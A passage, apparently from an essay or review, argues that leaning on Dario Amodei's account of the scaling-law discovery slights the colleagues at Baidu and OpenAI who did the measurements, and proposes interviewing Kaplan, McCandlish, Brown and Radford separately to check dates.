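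This is unfair to the colleagues and misleads readers about how the discovery happened. Teams at Baidu and OpenAI found the scaling laws through long series of measurements. A reader who hears only about one man's conviction may conclude that strong conviction is how to make the next such discovery.

Relying on Amodei's account also leaves out the best witnesses. Kaplan and McCandlish could say what they expected before they fitted the scaling curves, and Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, could say who had to be persuaded to fund the model. Their memories are no more reliable than Amodei's, and as Anthropic co-founders they have the same interest in how the story sounds. Radford, who built GPT-1 and GPT-2 and didn't join Anthropic, has less reason to protect the company's version. If interviewers asked each of them separately, before they had compared recollections, agreement on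 a date would be much stronger evidence than another interview with Amodei.
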